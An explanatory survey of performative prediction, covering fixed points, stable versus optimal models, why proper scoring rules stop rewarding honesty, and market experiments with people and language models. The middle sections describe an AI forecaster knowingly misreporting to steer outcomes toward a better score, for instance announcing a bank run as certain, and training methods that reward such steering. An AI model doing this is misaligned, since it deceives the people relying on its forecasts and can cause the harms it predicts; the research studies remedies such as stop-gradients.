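# Performative prediction: when forecasts change the outcomes they predict

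## How a forecast can change its own outcome

A forecast is performative when announcing it changes the probability of what it predicts, and performative prediction is the study of such forecasts. Most work in statistics and machine learning assumes that predictions don't affect outcomes. This is true of eclipses but often false where people are involved. Voters read election forecasts, drivers follow traffic predictions, and banks set interest rates using a model's estimate of who will default. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", performs an act instead of describing one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). Economists and sociologists argued over the problem from the 1920s onwards, and *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first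 version 2020) gave it a general form for machine learning.

Two running examples in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) show how a forecast can make itself true or false. In the first, a mortality model gives a hospital patient a high probability of dying, so the doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and move to supportive care, and the patient dies. If the withdrawal caused the death, the forecast was self-fulfilling. In the second, a readmission model flags a patient as likely to be back in hospital soon after discharge, so the staff arrange follow-up care and the patient stays at home. This forecast was self-defeating because the care it prompted prevented the readmission. Judged by the hospital's records alone, the mortality model would seem more accurate, even though only the readmission model helped its patient.

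### The response function and the debate over fixed points

Let p be the announced probability of an event, and let the response function f(p) be the event's actual probability after the announcement. The slope of f is the change in the actual probability per unit change in the announced probability. With a slope of 0.2, raising the announced probability by ten percentage points raises the actual probability by two. A slope of zero is the ordinary case, in which the forecast has no influence. The slope is positive for the mortality model and negative for the readmission model.

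A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after it is announced. If f(p) is the chance of the event after a forecast of p is announced, then a fixed point satisfies f(p) = p. This is the natural standard for an honest performative forecast. Suppose a forecaster privately expects 70% and knows that announcing 70% will raise the chance to 75%. Announcing 70% would then be wrong, and so would announcing 75% if that raised the chance further. It is not obvious that repeating this adjustment would ever lead to a fixed point.

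In his 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern, later a co-founder of game theory, concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could never yield a valid forecast of the economy. He reasoned that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that would change the quantities it predicted. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) retells his argument.

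The best-known illustration comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) tells a parable about the Last National Bank, which is sound in 1932 until its depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank really is insolvent. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that provokes behaviour that makes it true. By contrast, he observes, astronomers' predictions do not affect the orbit of Halley's comet. His main concern was racial prejudice. White trade unionists excluded Black workers from their unions as supposed strikebreakers, which left many of those workers with little except strikebreaking to live on. Merton mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in a footnote but does not pursue it.

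The bank has at least two fixed points. If everyone expects it to survive, it survives, and if everyone expects it to fail, it fails. Both forecasts come true when everyone believes them, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Accuracy also hides the forecast's influence on the outcome. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) adds to Merton's definition that some of the people involved must mistake the causal order and think their belief merely reflected the facts. Biggs tests for a self-fulfilling prophecy by asking whether a different belief would have led to a different result. In the notation above, a forecast that comes true identifies one point on the response function but not its slope.

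Two papers published in 1954 answered Morgenstern's doubt. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon about election forecasts, which may draw voters to the leader or the underdog. All three used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology about continuous maps of a bounded region into itself. For a single probability, elementary calculus is enough. Because the actual probability f(p) lies between 0 and 1, the difference f(p) − p is at least zero when the forecast p is 0 and at most zero when p is 1. If f is continuous, the difference must equal zero for some forecast, and that forecast matches the actual probability. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the same argument by noting that no one can draw an unbroken pencil line from the left side of a square to the right without touching the diagonal.

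The proof shows that a correct forecast exists but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the announcement, but may never know it in practice. Other critics challenged the proof's mathematical assumptions. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel's 1995 objection that continuous response functions rarely fit social life.

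If the outcome does not respond continuously to the forecast, there may be no correct forecast. In a concrete version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, an outbreak is certain unless officials prevent it, which they always can, and they act only when the announced risk is at least 50%. The outbreak never happens if the forecast is 50% or more and always happens if it is lower, so no forecast is correct. A forecaster who repeatedly changes the forecast to match the last outcome will alternate between 0% and 100% forever. Thresholds of this sort are common. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probability falls below a fixed cut-off.

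### Why the best mark can go to a wrong forecast

A forecast is a fixed point if it is still right after it has influenced the outcome. Machine learning judges a forecast by its loss, a penalty computed from the forecast and the outcome. When forecasts influence outcomes, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is not always a fixed point.

The Brier penalty is the squared gap between the announced probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. When the event's true chance is q, the expected penalty for announcing p works out as

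q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term reflects the uncertainty of the event. The second is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters who cannot influence the event do best by reporting exactly what they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The property requires q to stay fixed as p varies.

Suppose that when the forecast is p, an event's actual chance is f(p) = 0.64 + 0.2p. The event might be the victory of a candidate who gains a little from a bandwagon effect. A forecaster unaware of this influence starts by announcing 50%, which makes the actual chance 74%. After enough comparable cases, the forecaster notices the difference and announces 74%. That raises the chance to 78.8%, the next correction raises it to 79.8%, and the sequence settles at 80%. Each round cuts the remaining gap to a fifth of its size because the slope of f is 0.2. Retraining, which the papers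 call repeated risk minimization, means repeatedly fitting a forecast or model to the data that its previous version produced. The 80% forecast is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best forecast for the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

It does not earn the lowest penalty.

| Announced probability | Actual probability | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 0.250 |
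| 80% | 80% | 0.160 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.154 |
| 100% | 84% | 0.160 |

Replacing q with f(p) makes the expected penalty 0.6p² − 1.08p + 0.64, which is lowest at p = 0.9. The forecast of 90% is performatively optimal, meaning that it has the lowest expected error when each forecast's influence on the outcome is counted, even though it is eight percentage points higher than the resulting probability.

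The gain comes from what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering, as opposed to learning. If the chance had stayed at 80%, moving the announcement from 80% to 90% would have raised the penalty from 0.160 to 0.170 because the forecast would have been wrong. But the announcement also raises the chance to 82%, and an event nearer to certainty is easier to forecast. This lowers the penalty by 0.016, more than the 0.010 added by the error. A forecaster who knows the response function and cares only about the penalty has a reason to announce 90%.

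The example is a special case of a biased-coin model from Perdomo and colleagues. The coin's tilt away from 50% equals μ, which the forecast cannot affect, plus ε times the forecast's own tilt. Here μ is 0.24 and ε is 0.2. The stable forecast tilts by μ/(1 − ε), or 30 percentage points, and the optimal one by μ/(1 − 2ε), or 40 points. The two are equal only when ε is zero.

### From one forecast to a trained model

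A bank's credit model makes thousands of forecasts at once, and it can affect more than the outcomes. A high estimated risk may bring a high interest rate, which makes default likelier. Applicants may also rearrange their finances to look better to the model. Perdomo and colleagues cover both effects with one device. Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A distribution map D assigns to every θ the distribution of data D(θ) that arises once the bank puts that model to use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on a data point z, the performative risk is the expected loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

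PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z a sample from D(θ).

An optimal model minimises PR. A stable model θ* meets a weaker condition, which is that no other model has a lower expected loss on the fixed distribution D(θ*). Stability is easier to check, since the bank only has to collect current data, fit a new model and see whether the old one does as well. It also requires less than the fixed point of the 1954 papers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the available models may be too simple to describe the population correctly, and that a stable model only has to be the best of them on the data it gives rise to.

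The general theory uses sensitivity in place of the slope. A map is ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by one unit never moves the data distribution by more than ε. The theory measures this movement with the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other.

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues is that retraining converges to a single stable model whenever ε < γ/β, where γ and β are properties of the loss function. The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. When γ is large, even a small departure from the best parameters raises the loss substantially. The smoothness β limits how much the gradient of the loss, or a data point's pull on the parameters, can change when the data point moves by one unit. (The formal condition puts the same limit on changes in the parameters.)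 So β/γ limits how far the best-fitting model moves when the data move by one unit, while ε limits how far the data move when the model does. Their product limits the gap between two models after a round of retraining, relative to the gap before it. If the product is below 1, every round shrinks the gap and the models converge to one point. In the bandwagon example, γ and β are both 2, the product is 0.2, and the gap shrinks to a fifth of its size each round.

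All of the conditions are necessary. Retraining can fail to converge when sensitivity is too high. If the response function were f(p) = 1 − p, which has a sensitivity of exactly 1, a forecaster starting at 60% would go to 40%, back to 60%, and so on without end, never reaching the fixed point at 50%. The need for strong convexity is more surprising, because in ordinary machine learning a loss without strong curvature usually only slows training. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a parameter θ between −1 and 1, an outcome y equal to εθ, and a loss of βyθ, which is a straight line in θ. The best parameter is −1 when y is positive and 1 when y is negative, so retraining jumps between the two ends however small ε is. Without smoothness, a slight shift in the data can change the gradient abruptly, and retraining can again fail to settle.

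Convergence would matter little if stable models predicted badly. Another theorem shows that every stable model is within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. For the bandwagon forecast, this bound is 20 percentage points, and the actual distance is 10.

Perdomo and colleagues then tested retraining in a simulation of credit scoring. They took 18,357 records from a public dataset of borrowers, about 45% of whom had defaulted, and fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. Simulated applicants could adjust three of the ten features: the use of existing credit lines, the number of open lines and the number of real estate loans. Each applicant changed these to lower their predicted risk, by an amount proportional to ε. The simulation left each person's default record unchanged. Retraining converged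 within a few rounds when ε was small but diverged when it was large.

The simulation supports the general pattern but tests the threshold poorly. The authors' settings put γ/β below 0.03, and only one of their values of ε, 0.01, met the condition. They also ran a variant that takes a single gradient step per round. It converged when ε was small, even though none of their values met its stricter condition. The guarantee is evidently conservative, at least for this problem. The simulation doesn't show how strongly real borrowers respond, because the authors used a formula for the applicants' reactions.

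### When a stable forecast is the worst one

The result about distance is less reassuring than it seemed. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem with a well-behaved loss where the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. This happens once ε exceeds γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining. When ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining in this problem reliably converges to the worst model.

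Changing the bandwagon numbers produces the same effect. Let the response function be 0.2 + 0.6p. The slope of 0.6 is below 1, so retraining converges, and the fixed point is 50%. The expected Brier penalty there is 0.25, the highest of any forecast, and announcing either 0% or 100% would reduce it to 0.20. The distance bound still holds but is uninformative, because it allows a gap of 60 percentage points and no forecast can be more than 50 points from the stable one. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces keep confirming it and don't show that a different model would have produced data with less error.

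They propose searching for the optimum directly. Below the γ/(2β) threshold, and under a further condition on how the distributions for different models combine, the performative risk has a single minimum that standard methods can find. They also propose estimating the distribution map first and then choosing the best model according to the estimate. Both approaches need more information than retraining does. Kehrenberg and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that finding an optimal model generally requires exploring the entire distribution map, and that confirming a model is optimal means comparing it with every alternative on the data that each alternative would produce.

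Data on how people react to predictions are scarce. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records a distribution map, which links each model to the data that result from using it. Experiments in the field use invented distributions, or real data with an invented reaction added. Retraining also needs many samples, and a bank may have to wait years to see who defaults. The original framework assumes that people respond only to the current model, regardless of earlier ones, though later work has added gradual adaptation. The mathematics is well developed, but researchers mostly assume the value of its main constant, the sensitivity ε, which limits how much the data can shift when the model changes.

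In 2025, Perdomo returned to the 1954 question with a method that no longer requires the response function to be known or continuous. It applies where forecasts affect outcomes but do not change the features, and it produces calibrated forecasts, which means roughly that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The forecaster makes predictions over many rounds, corrects for past misses, and at the end picks at random among the rules used along the way. The calibration error falls roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Choosing at random lets the method handle jumps in the response function. In the outbreak example, a forecaster who tosses a coin between 49% and 51% announces 50% on average, and the outbreak occurs half the time, so the forecasts appear calibrated to anyone who cannot distinguish 49% from 51%.

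Perdomo doubts that such forecasts are worth much. He considers an event whose actual chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast, so no single forecast is correct. Choosing randomly between 50% and a number just above it can bring calibration as close to perfect as one likes, but the expected Brier penalty is about 0.25, practically the worst possible. Announcing either 0% or 100% lowers the penalty to 0.01, although the event then has a 1% chance in the first case and a 99% chance in the second.

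## Why proper scoring rules stop rewarding honesty

The theory of proper scoring rules has always assumed that forecasters don't influence the outcomes they predict, so the bandwagon forecaster who announces 90% when the chance is 82% is not exploiting a quirk of the Brier penalty. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, note that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper on scoring. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop the assumption and ask whether any scoring rule still makes honesty the forecaster's best choice.

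The argument starts from a forecaster, human or AI, that chooses the report with the highest expected score. The forecaster knows the response function f, but the person asking for the forecast does not. The forecaster also accounts for its own influence, judging a report of p by the score it would expect if the event then had probability f(p). An honest report is a fixed point, where f(p) = p. Under these assumptions, the report with the highest expected score is usually one the forecaster knows to be wrong.

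### Why predictable events score better

For any single report, the expected score is a straight-line function of the event's true probability, because it averages two fixed scores, one for each outcome, weighted by their chances. If the lines for all possible reports are drawn on one graph, a proper rule makes the honest report's line the highest at each true probability. The expected score from honest reporting therefore follows the upper edge of all the lines, which is convex, meaning that it can only bend upwards.

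Under a proper scoring rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of the event's probability, so it is highest at one end of the probability range. For example, the Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, averages −0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and 0 for an event that is certain to happen or certain not to. This is harmless when the forecaster cannot influence the probability, but a forecaster that can influence it also gains by pushing it towards 0 or 1.

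Calculus gives the balance between this gain and the loss of accuracy. Take a response function with a constant slope α below one half. The expected Brier penalty is f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))². When p rises slightly, f(p) rises α times as much, so the first term changes at the rate α(1 − 2f(p)) and the second at the rate 2(1 − α)(p − f(p)). If the lowest penalty lies strictly between 0 and 1, the two rates cancel there, which simplifies to

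p − f(p) = α(p − ½).

The left side is the forecaster's error. In the bandwagon example it is 0.2 × 0.4, or eight percentage points. When the slope is positive, the forecaster exaggerates, announcing a probability further from 50% than the true one. A negative slope reverses the sign of the error, so when the forecaster announces 70%, the event's true probability is somewhat higher.

The equation also shows that exaggeration grows with the slope α. The best report is (1 − α)/(1 − 2α) times as far from 50% as the fixed point is, or 4/3 times as far at a slope of 0.2 and 3 times as far at 0.4. If that distance would take the report past 0% or 100%, the best report is whichever limit it would pass. When the slope is above one half, the best report is always 0% or 100%.

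### A forecast that causes a bank run

In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes an AI system's estimate of the chance of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Retraining ends at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above. A first forecast of 55% makes the chance 53.8%, announcing 53.8% lowers it further, and the forecasts keep falling towards 10%. A first forecast of 65% climbs in the same way. The 60% forecast is correct but unstable, because the slope there is above 1 and small gaps grow.

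The paper gives the function and its fixed points. Applying the Brier formula to that function yields these penalties:

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Announcing a 100% chance of a run earns the lowest penalty of any forecast. The best low forecast, about 3%, earns a noticeably higher one. The 100% forecast is off by only 5.4 percentage points, so anyone checking the newspaper's record would think it a good forecast, even though announcing 10% would have left the bank with a 90% chance of surviving. The penalty ignores the harm a run does. The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% receive the same penalty because both leave the event equally predictable.

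### Every proper rule fails somewhere

Choosing another scoring rule does not remove the problem. A rule is strictly proper if misreporting always worsens the expected score of a forecaster without influence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule fails for some response function, even one with a slope below 1 and a single fixed point. Their proof starts with the case where every announcement makes itself exactly true, so that f(p) = p. Every report is then honest, but because the expected score of an honest report is a strictly convex function of p, any report between 0% and 100% scores worse than some other report. The proof then changes f slightly, so that only the first report is still a fixed point. The second report is now slightly inaccurate, but if the change is small enough, it keeps most of its advantage. For instance, if f(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p, the only fixed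 point is 60%, which has an expected Brier penalty of 0.24. Announcing 100% makes the chance 96% and lowers the expected penalty to 0.04.

Such failures are also typical. Suppose that the response function is drawn at random from a range of smooth curves, so that any particular height or slope at a given point has probability zero. Then, under mild conditions, the probability that an optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 is a fixed point is zero. A tiny misreport at a fixed point barely reduces accuracy, so the fixed point can be optimal only if no such misreport makes the event more predictable. With two outcomes, this requires either that the response function be exactly flat at the fixed point or that the fixed point lie exactly where an honest forecast has the worst expected score, which is 50% for the Brier penalty. Either would be a coincidence. However, the theorem counts an error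 of a thousandth of a percentage point as a failure, so it is little guide to how much dishonesty to expect.

The paper shows that, for two outcomes, the error is at most the steepest slope of f times a ratio that depends on the scoring rule. This ratio is the steepness of the honest-score curve at the report divided by its curvature there. For the Brier penalty it never exceeds one half, so a slope of at most 0.2 limits the error to ten percentage points. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, limits the error more tightly because its ratio is at most about 0.22. Under this score, the bandwagon forecaster would announce about 85.5% instead of 90%.

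Dividing the bound on the error by one minus the slope gives a bound on the distance between the report and the fixed point. This bound becomes useless as the slope approaches 1. One function in the paper rises with a slope of 0.97 until it reaches 80% and then stays flat, so its only fixed point is 80%. Announcing 0% leaves the event with a 2.4% chance and gives an expected penalty of 0.024, compared with 0.16 for the honest forecast of 80%. The 0% forecast is off by only 2.4 percentage points, but it makes the event almost 78 points less likely than the honest forecast would, so a small error is not evidence that a forecast had little influence.

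With two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired by using an exponential scoring rule. If the honest score grows in proportion to e^(Kp), its steepness divided by its curvature is 1/K everywhere, and a large K keeps the report close to the truth. But the stakes become very uneven. To keep the error within one percentage point when the slope may reach 0.2, K has to be 20. Overstating a probability by a given amount then lowers the expected score about nine million times as much at 90% as at 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a tight guarantee must have stakes that vary exponentially. No one could realistically pay a human expert on such a scale, and a model trained this way might predict badly wherever the stakes were low.

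Exponential rules also give the forecaster a strong incentive to steer toward a particular fixed point. In the bank example, a rule whose honest score rises steeply with p would lead to a forecast near 90%, and its mirror image would lead to one near 10%. Both forecasts would be approximately honest, so whoever picked the rule would in effect decide whether the bank was likely to fail.

With three or more outcomes, no strictly proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all response functions of a given strength. Unlike in the two-outcome case, the forecaster can move reported probability between outcomes in a way that barely changes the honest score but shifts the actual probabilities towards ones that allow a better score. When influence is weak, the unavoidable error is at least a constant times the strength of the influence. The constant in the proof is only about 0.013, so the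 theorem does not rule out a fairly good rule.

To estimate typical errors, the authors generated 1,000 random linear response functions with five outcomes and computed the best report for each under the quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier penalty. They abandoned 52 runs that had not finished after two minutes. In the remaining 948, the mean error was 0.100, the median error was 0.076, and the mean distance from the fixed point was 0.152. These are Euclidean distances (the square root of the summed squared gaps for the five outcomes), not percentage points. With two outcomes, a distance of 0.100 would mean that each probability was off by about seven percentage points. The strength of the influence predicted the error only loosely, with a correlation of 0.31, and the position of the fixed point predicted it slightly better. These averages depend on how the authors drew their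 functions. The simulated forecasts had a great deal of influence, because announcing one outcome as certain instead of another replaced the whole distribution with an unrelated one.

### Taking the influence out of the calculation

*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) proposes a remedy that keeps the scoring rule but changes what the forecaster optimises. The forecaster chooses its report using what programmers call a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a changing quantity as constant. Here that quantity is the outcome distribution. With the distribution held fixed, the forecaster can always improve its score unless it is already at a fixed point.

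Under a strictly proper rule, a performatively stable forecast must be a fixed point. Retraining and training by repeated gradient steps both search for such a forecast. Each gradient step adjusts the model in the direction that would have improved the score of its announced probability on the observed outcome. The adjustment does not account for the possibility that a different announcement would have led to a different outcome. Forecasts that start close to a fixed point converge to it if the response function is not too steep there.

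Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for no-regret learning, which compares a forecaster's total score with that of the best alternative. They judge the alternatives on the outcomes that followed the forecaster's own announcements. Under some technical conditions, average regret then shrinks to zero exactly when the average error does. If they instead judged each alternative on the outcomes it would have caused, a forecaster could achieve low regret only by steering outcomes. In their model, a prediction market with only small traders also ends up close to a fixed point.

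With all of these methods, the fixed point the forecaster reaches depends on where it starts, as in the bank example. The paper treats this as safer than letting the forecaster select the outcome that suits its score, though it may make little difference to depositors. These methods are most attractive when there is only one fixed point and it is acceptable. Checking this beforehand requires some knowledge of the response function, which the paper assumes the person asking for the forecast doesn't have.

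Boeken and colleagues instead drop the event's uncertainty from the expected Brier penalty, leaving only the squared error, (p − f(p))². The scorer has to estimate this error from at least two outcomes that follow the same forecast. With two, the scorer takes the squared gap between the forecast and the share of events that happened, then subtracts 0.25 if exactly one happened. On average the result equals (p − f(p))², so every fixed point has an expected penalty of zero and the forecaster has no reason to prefer one to another. The method suits forecasts about many similar loans or patients better than forecasts of a single election, which has only one outcome.

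### Would a forecaster count its own influence?

The incentive to misreport can weaken if forecasters care about more than their score, for example because someone might check their work. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits with an expected fine that grows with the gap between the report and the event's original probability, before any announcement. In one version of the model, the announcement moves the event's probability part of the way towards the report. The bandwagon example fits this version, with an original probability of 80%. However large the fine, a strictly proper rule still rewards some misreporting unless the original probability is 50% or the event is already certain either way, because a very small misreport attracts almost no fine but still changes the event's probability. Fines do reduce the exaggeration. By Chan's formula, the bandwagon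 forecaster announces 90% without a fine, and 81% if the expected fine is 5.4 times the squared misreport.

In this model, forecasters report honestly if they are paid a flat fee and checked only by audits, because their reports can then affect only the fine. But the auditor must be able to recognise the right probability, and Chan considers it unclear how anyone could impose such a penalty on an algorithm. The original probability can also be the wrong standard for the audit. In another version of the model, confident forecasts make an election closer, perhaps because the favourite's supporters stay at home. Truthfully reporting an original probability of 80% lowers it to about 69%, so the forecaster would pass the audit with a forecast that is no longer correct.

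A forecaster must also know how strongly its reports affect events. If the bandwagon forecaster knew the fixed point but believed the slope was 0.1 instead of 0.2, it would announce about 84%, so underestimating its influence would make it more honest. To find the true slope, it would have to vary its announcements and compare the results.

Whether a machine-learning system takes its own influence into account depends on its training. A model trained only on past data cannot change the outcomes in those data, so steering never improves its training score. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that such a model may never learn to steer. When it can influence an event, it might search for a fixed point, a forecast that matches what it predicts will happen after the announcement. To do this, the model would have to predict its forecast's effect without exploiting it. A model that did not predict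 this effect could be wrong, like the bandwagon forecaster who begins by announcing 50%.

Other kinds of training bring back the incentive to steer outcomes. Policy-gradient methods, common in reinforcement learning, make a model more likely to repeat reports that earned high scores, including those that scored well because they changed the outcome. Q-learning estimates the average score of each possible report and picks the report with the highest estimate, which is the performatively optimal one. Developers can also reintroduce the incentive without noticing if they try several learning algorithms on live forecasts and keep the one with the best total score, since this tends to select an algorithm that steers. How often this happens in practice is an open question, because the paper's simulations calculate the best report directly and do not train a model.

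## Forecasts that move markets

Market prices depend partly on what people expect them to be, but outside a laboratory nobody knows the response function. Experimenters can write one themselves. In Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, six people forecast a price and a computer then sets it by the rule

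price = 60 ± (20/21) × (average forecast − 60),

plus a small random shock. The plus sign gives positive feedback, as in a share market, where optimism raises demand and so raises the price. The minus sign gives negative feedback, as in farming, where producers who expect a high price grow more and so push the price down. Both versions have a single fixed point at 60, and their slopes are equal in size.

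Suppose forecasters in two markets make the same wrong forecast, averaging 70. Under positive feedback, the price comes out at about 69.5, so the forecast looks nearly right, missing by only half a unit. Under negative feedback, the price comes out at about 50.5, and the forecast misses by nearly 20.

In *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004) divided 78 participants into 13 markets of six and gave each market one kind of feedback. They paid participants for accuracy, and the participants did not know the pricing rule. Hommes (2013) reports in *Reflexivity, Expectations Feedback and almost Self-fulfilling Equilibria* that under negative feedback, the six forecasts took about ten periods to agree, but the price was close to 60 after five or six. Under positive feedback, the forecasts agreed on the wrong price within two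 or three periods, and the price kept drifting around 60 without settling. One group in Hommes (2013), *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity*, agreed on about 30. Under the pricing rule, that forecast produces a price of about 31.4, so the group's forecast was off by less than 5% even though the price was half what it should have been.

The difference comes from how cautiously participants update their forecasts, not from the strength of the feedback, which was the same in both treatments. Under simple retraining, where everyone always forecasts the last price, the gap from 60 shrinks by only a twenty-first each round in either market, though under negative feedback the price also jumps from one side of 60 to the other. One of the rules that Hommes uses to model the participants is more cautious and moves a forecast 65% of the way towards the last price. Under negative feedback,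 the old forecast and the new price lie on opposite sides of 60, so their deviations from it partly cancel and the gap falls to about 27% of its size each round. Under positive feedback, 97% of the gap remains. In his simulations, forecasters switch to whichever rule has been doing best. The cautious rule comes to dominate the negative-feedback market, while rules that extrapolate the latest trend come to dominate the positive-feedback market.

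### Bubbles among people and language models

An earlier experiment, which Hommes and others published in 2008, used the positive-feedback rule, except that each period's price depended on forecasts of the next period's price. The asset paid 3 per period and the interest rate was 5%, so the asset was worth 60. The change in timing allows a bubble in which every forecast is correct while the gap between the price and 60 grows by 5% a period. If everyone expects a price of 70 next period, the current price is about 69.5, and the forecast of 70 comes true as long as everyone then expects 70.5 for the period after that.

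Five of the six human groups produced bubbles, most of which grew faster than this one. Hommes reports that the price in one group passed 900 before it reached a cap on forecasts and crashed. A 2005 version included computer traders that always forecast 60 and had more influence on the price as it moved away from 60. None of the three groups he shows from that version had such a bubble, though the price in one oscillated throughout.

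*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models in the 2008 market, with six agents and 50 periods as before. In each period, an agent earned 1,300 points minus an amount proportional to its squared forecast error, or nothing if its forecast was off by more than 7. The paper defines a bubble as a price above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three periods in a row.

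When all six agents ran on the same model, o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B produced a bubble in every run, and Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of runs. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash forecast 60 or very close to it throughout. The remaining seven models formed no bubbles, but at least 79% of their agents made systematic errors. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles need moderate ability, enough to extrapolate a trend but too little to work out what the asset is worth. In one test, Qwen3-14B stopped forming bubbles when they switched off its reasoning, which supports the idea that bubbles need some minimum ability.

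Mixed markets were much less predictable. About half of 50 runs with the same combination of six different models ended in a bubble, some after 25 calm periods, even though only two of the six models had formed bubbles on their own. Two models had forecast 60 on their own, but prices in the mixed market rose higher than they could have if both had kept doing so.

To see why those models changed, the researchers placed GPT-5 Mini or Gemini-3-Flash among five Qwen3-14B agents. Both began by forecasting 60, then followed the trend. This was sensible because the price stays at 60 only when the group as a whole forecasts 60. If five agents forecast 500 and the sixth forecasts 60, the price is about 409, and an agent that keeps forecasting 60 earns nothing. Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict the other agents' forecasts and averaged 536 points a period, against 320 for GPT-5 Mini. It also made the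 bubbles sharper, while GPT-5 Mini slowed them down. A forecaster that accurately anticipates others' mistakes can therefore make a market less stable.

Gemini-3-Flash had the advantage of prior knowledge, though. It sometimes cited the pricing equation, which was not in its instructions, and could identify the original experiment when asked. None of the models could correctly state how high the human bubbles had gone, so they were probably not reproducing memorized results. The study tested only one fully mixed market and does not show how such agents would behave with real money and outside news.

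### Did an option formula create the prices it explained?

Real markets have no known pricing rule, so a forecast's influence on prices is much harder to establish. The best-known case concerns options, which are rights to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a preset price. In 1973, the year the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option is worth. The formula depends on the share's volatility, or how much its price will fluctuate. Nobody can observe this in advance, but traders can use the formula to calculate the volatility implied by an option's market price. If the formula is right, options on the same share should all imply the same volatility, whatever their preset prices. In tests by the economist Mark Rubinstein, prices fitted this pattern well until the stock market crash of October 1987.

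In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) argue that the Black-Scholes option-pricing formula succeeded because people used it. Traders bought options priced below the formula's values and sold those priced above them, which pushed prices towards those values. Markets also changed in ways that made the formula's assumptions, such as zero trading costs, more accurate. In the terms used for forecasts, the response function had a positive slope.

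Option prices later stopped fitting the formula. Athenarium's *Derivatives, marijuana and thalidomide*, which retells MacKenzie and Millo's history, describes how, after share indices fell by about 20% in one day, traders came to expect crashes. Options that pay out after a large fall became more expensive relative to the formula's prices, a pattern traders call the volatility skew.

Using the formula to price options was self-fulfilling, but using it to hedge may have contributed to the crash. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, give 1987 as their main example of hedging that undermines a model's own assumptions. Many large investors had bought "portfolio insurance", which used the formula to decide how many share-index futures to sell as prices fell. A few investors could do this safely, but when many did it together, their selling probably deepened the fall and helped break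 the formula's assumption that prices never jump.

The rival explanation is that the formula simply described option prices well and would have done so whether or not anyone traded on it. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and Its Worlds*, quotes the economist Stephen Ross, who in 1987 called option pricing the most successful theory in economics at explaining data. The skew counts against this view, because the formula stopped fitting prices well soon after Ross wrote.

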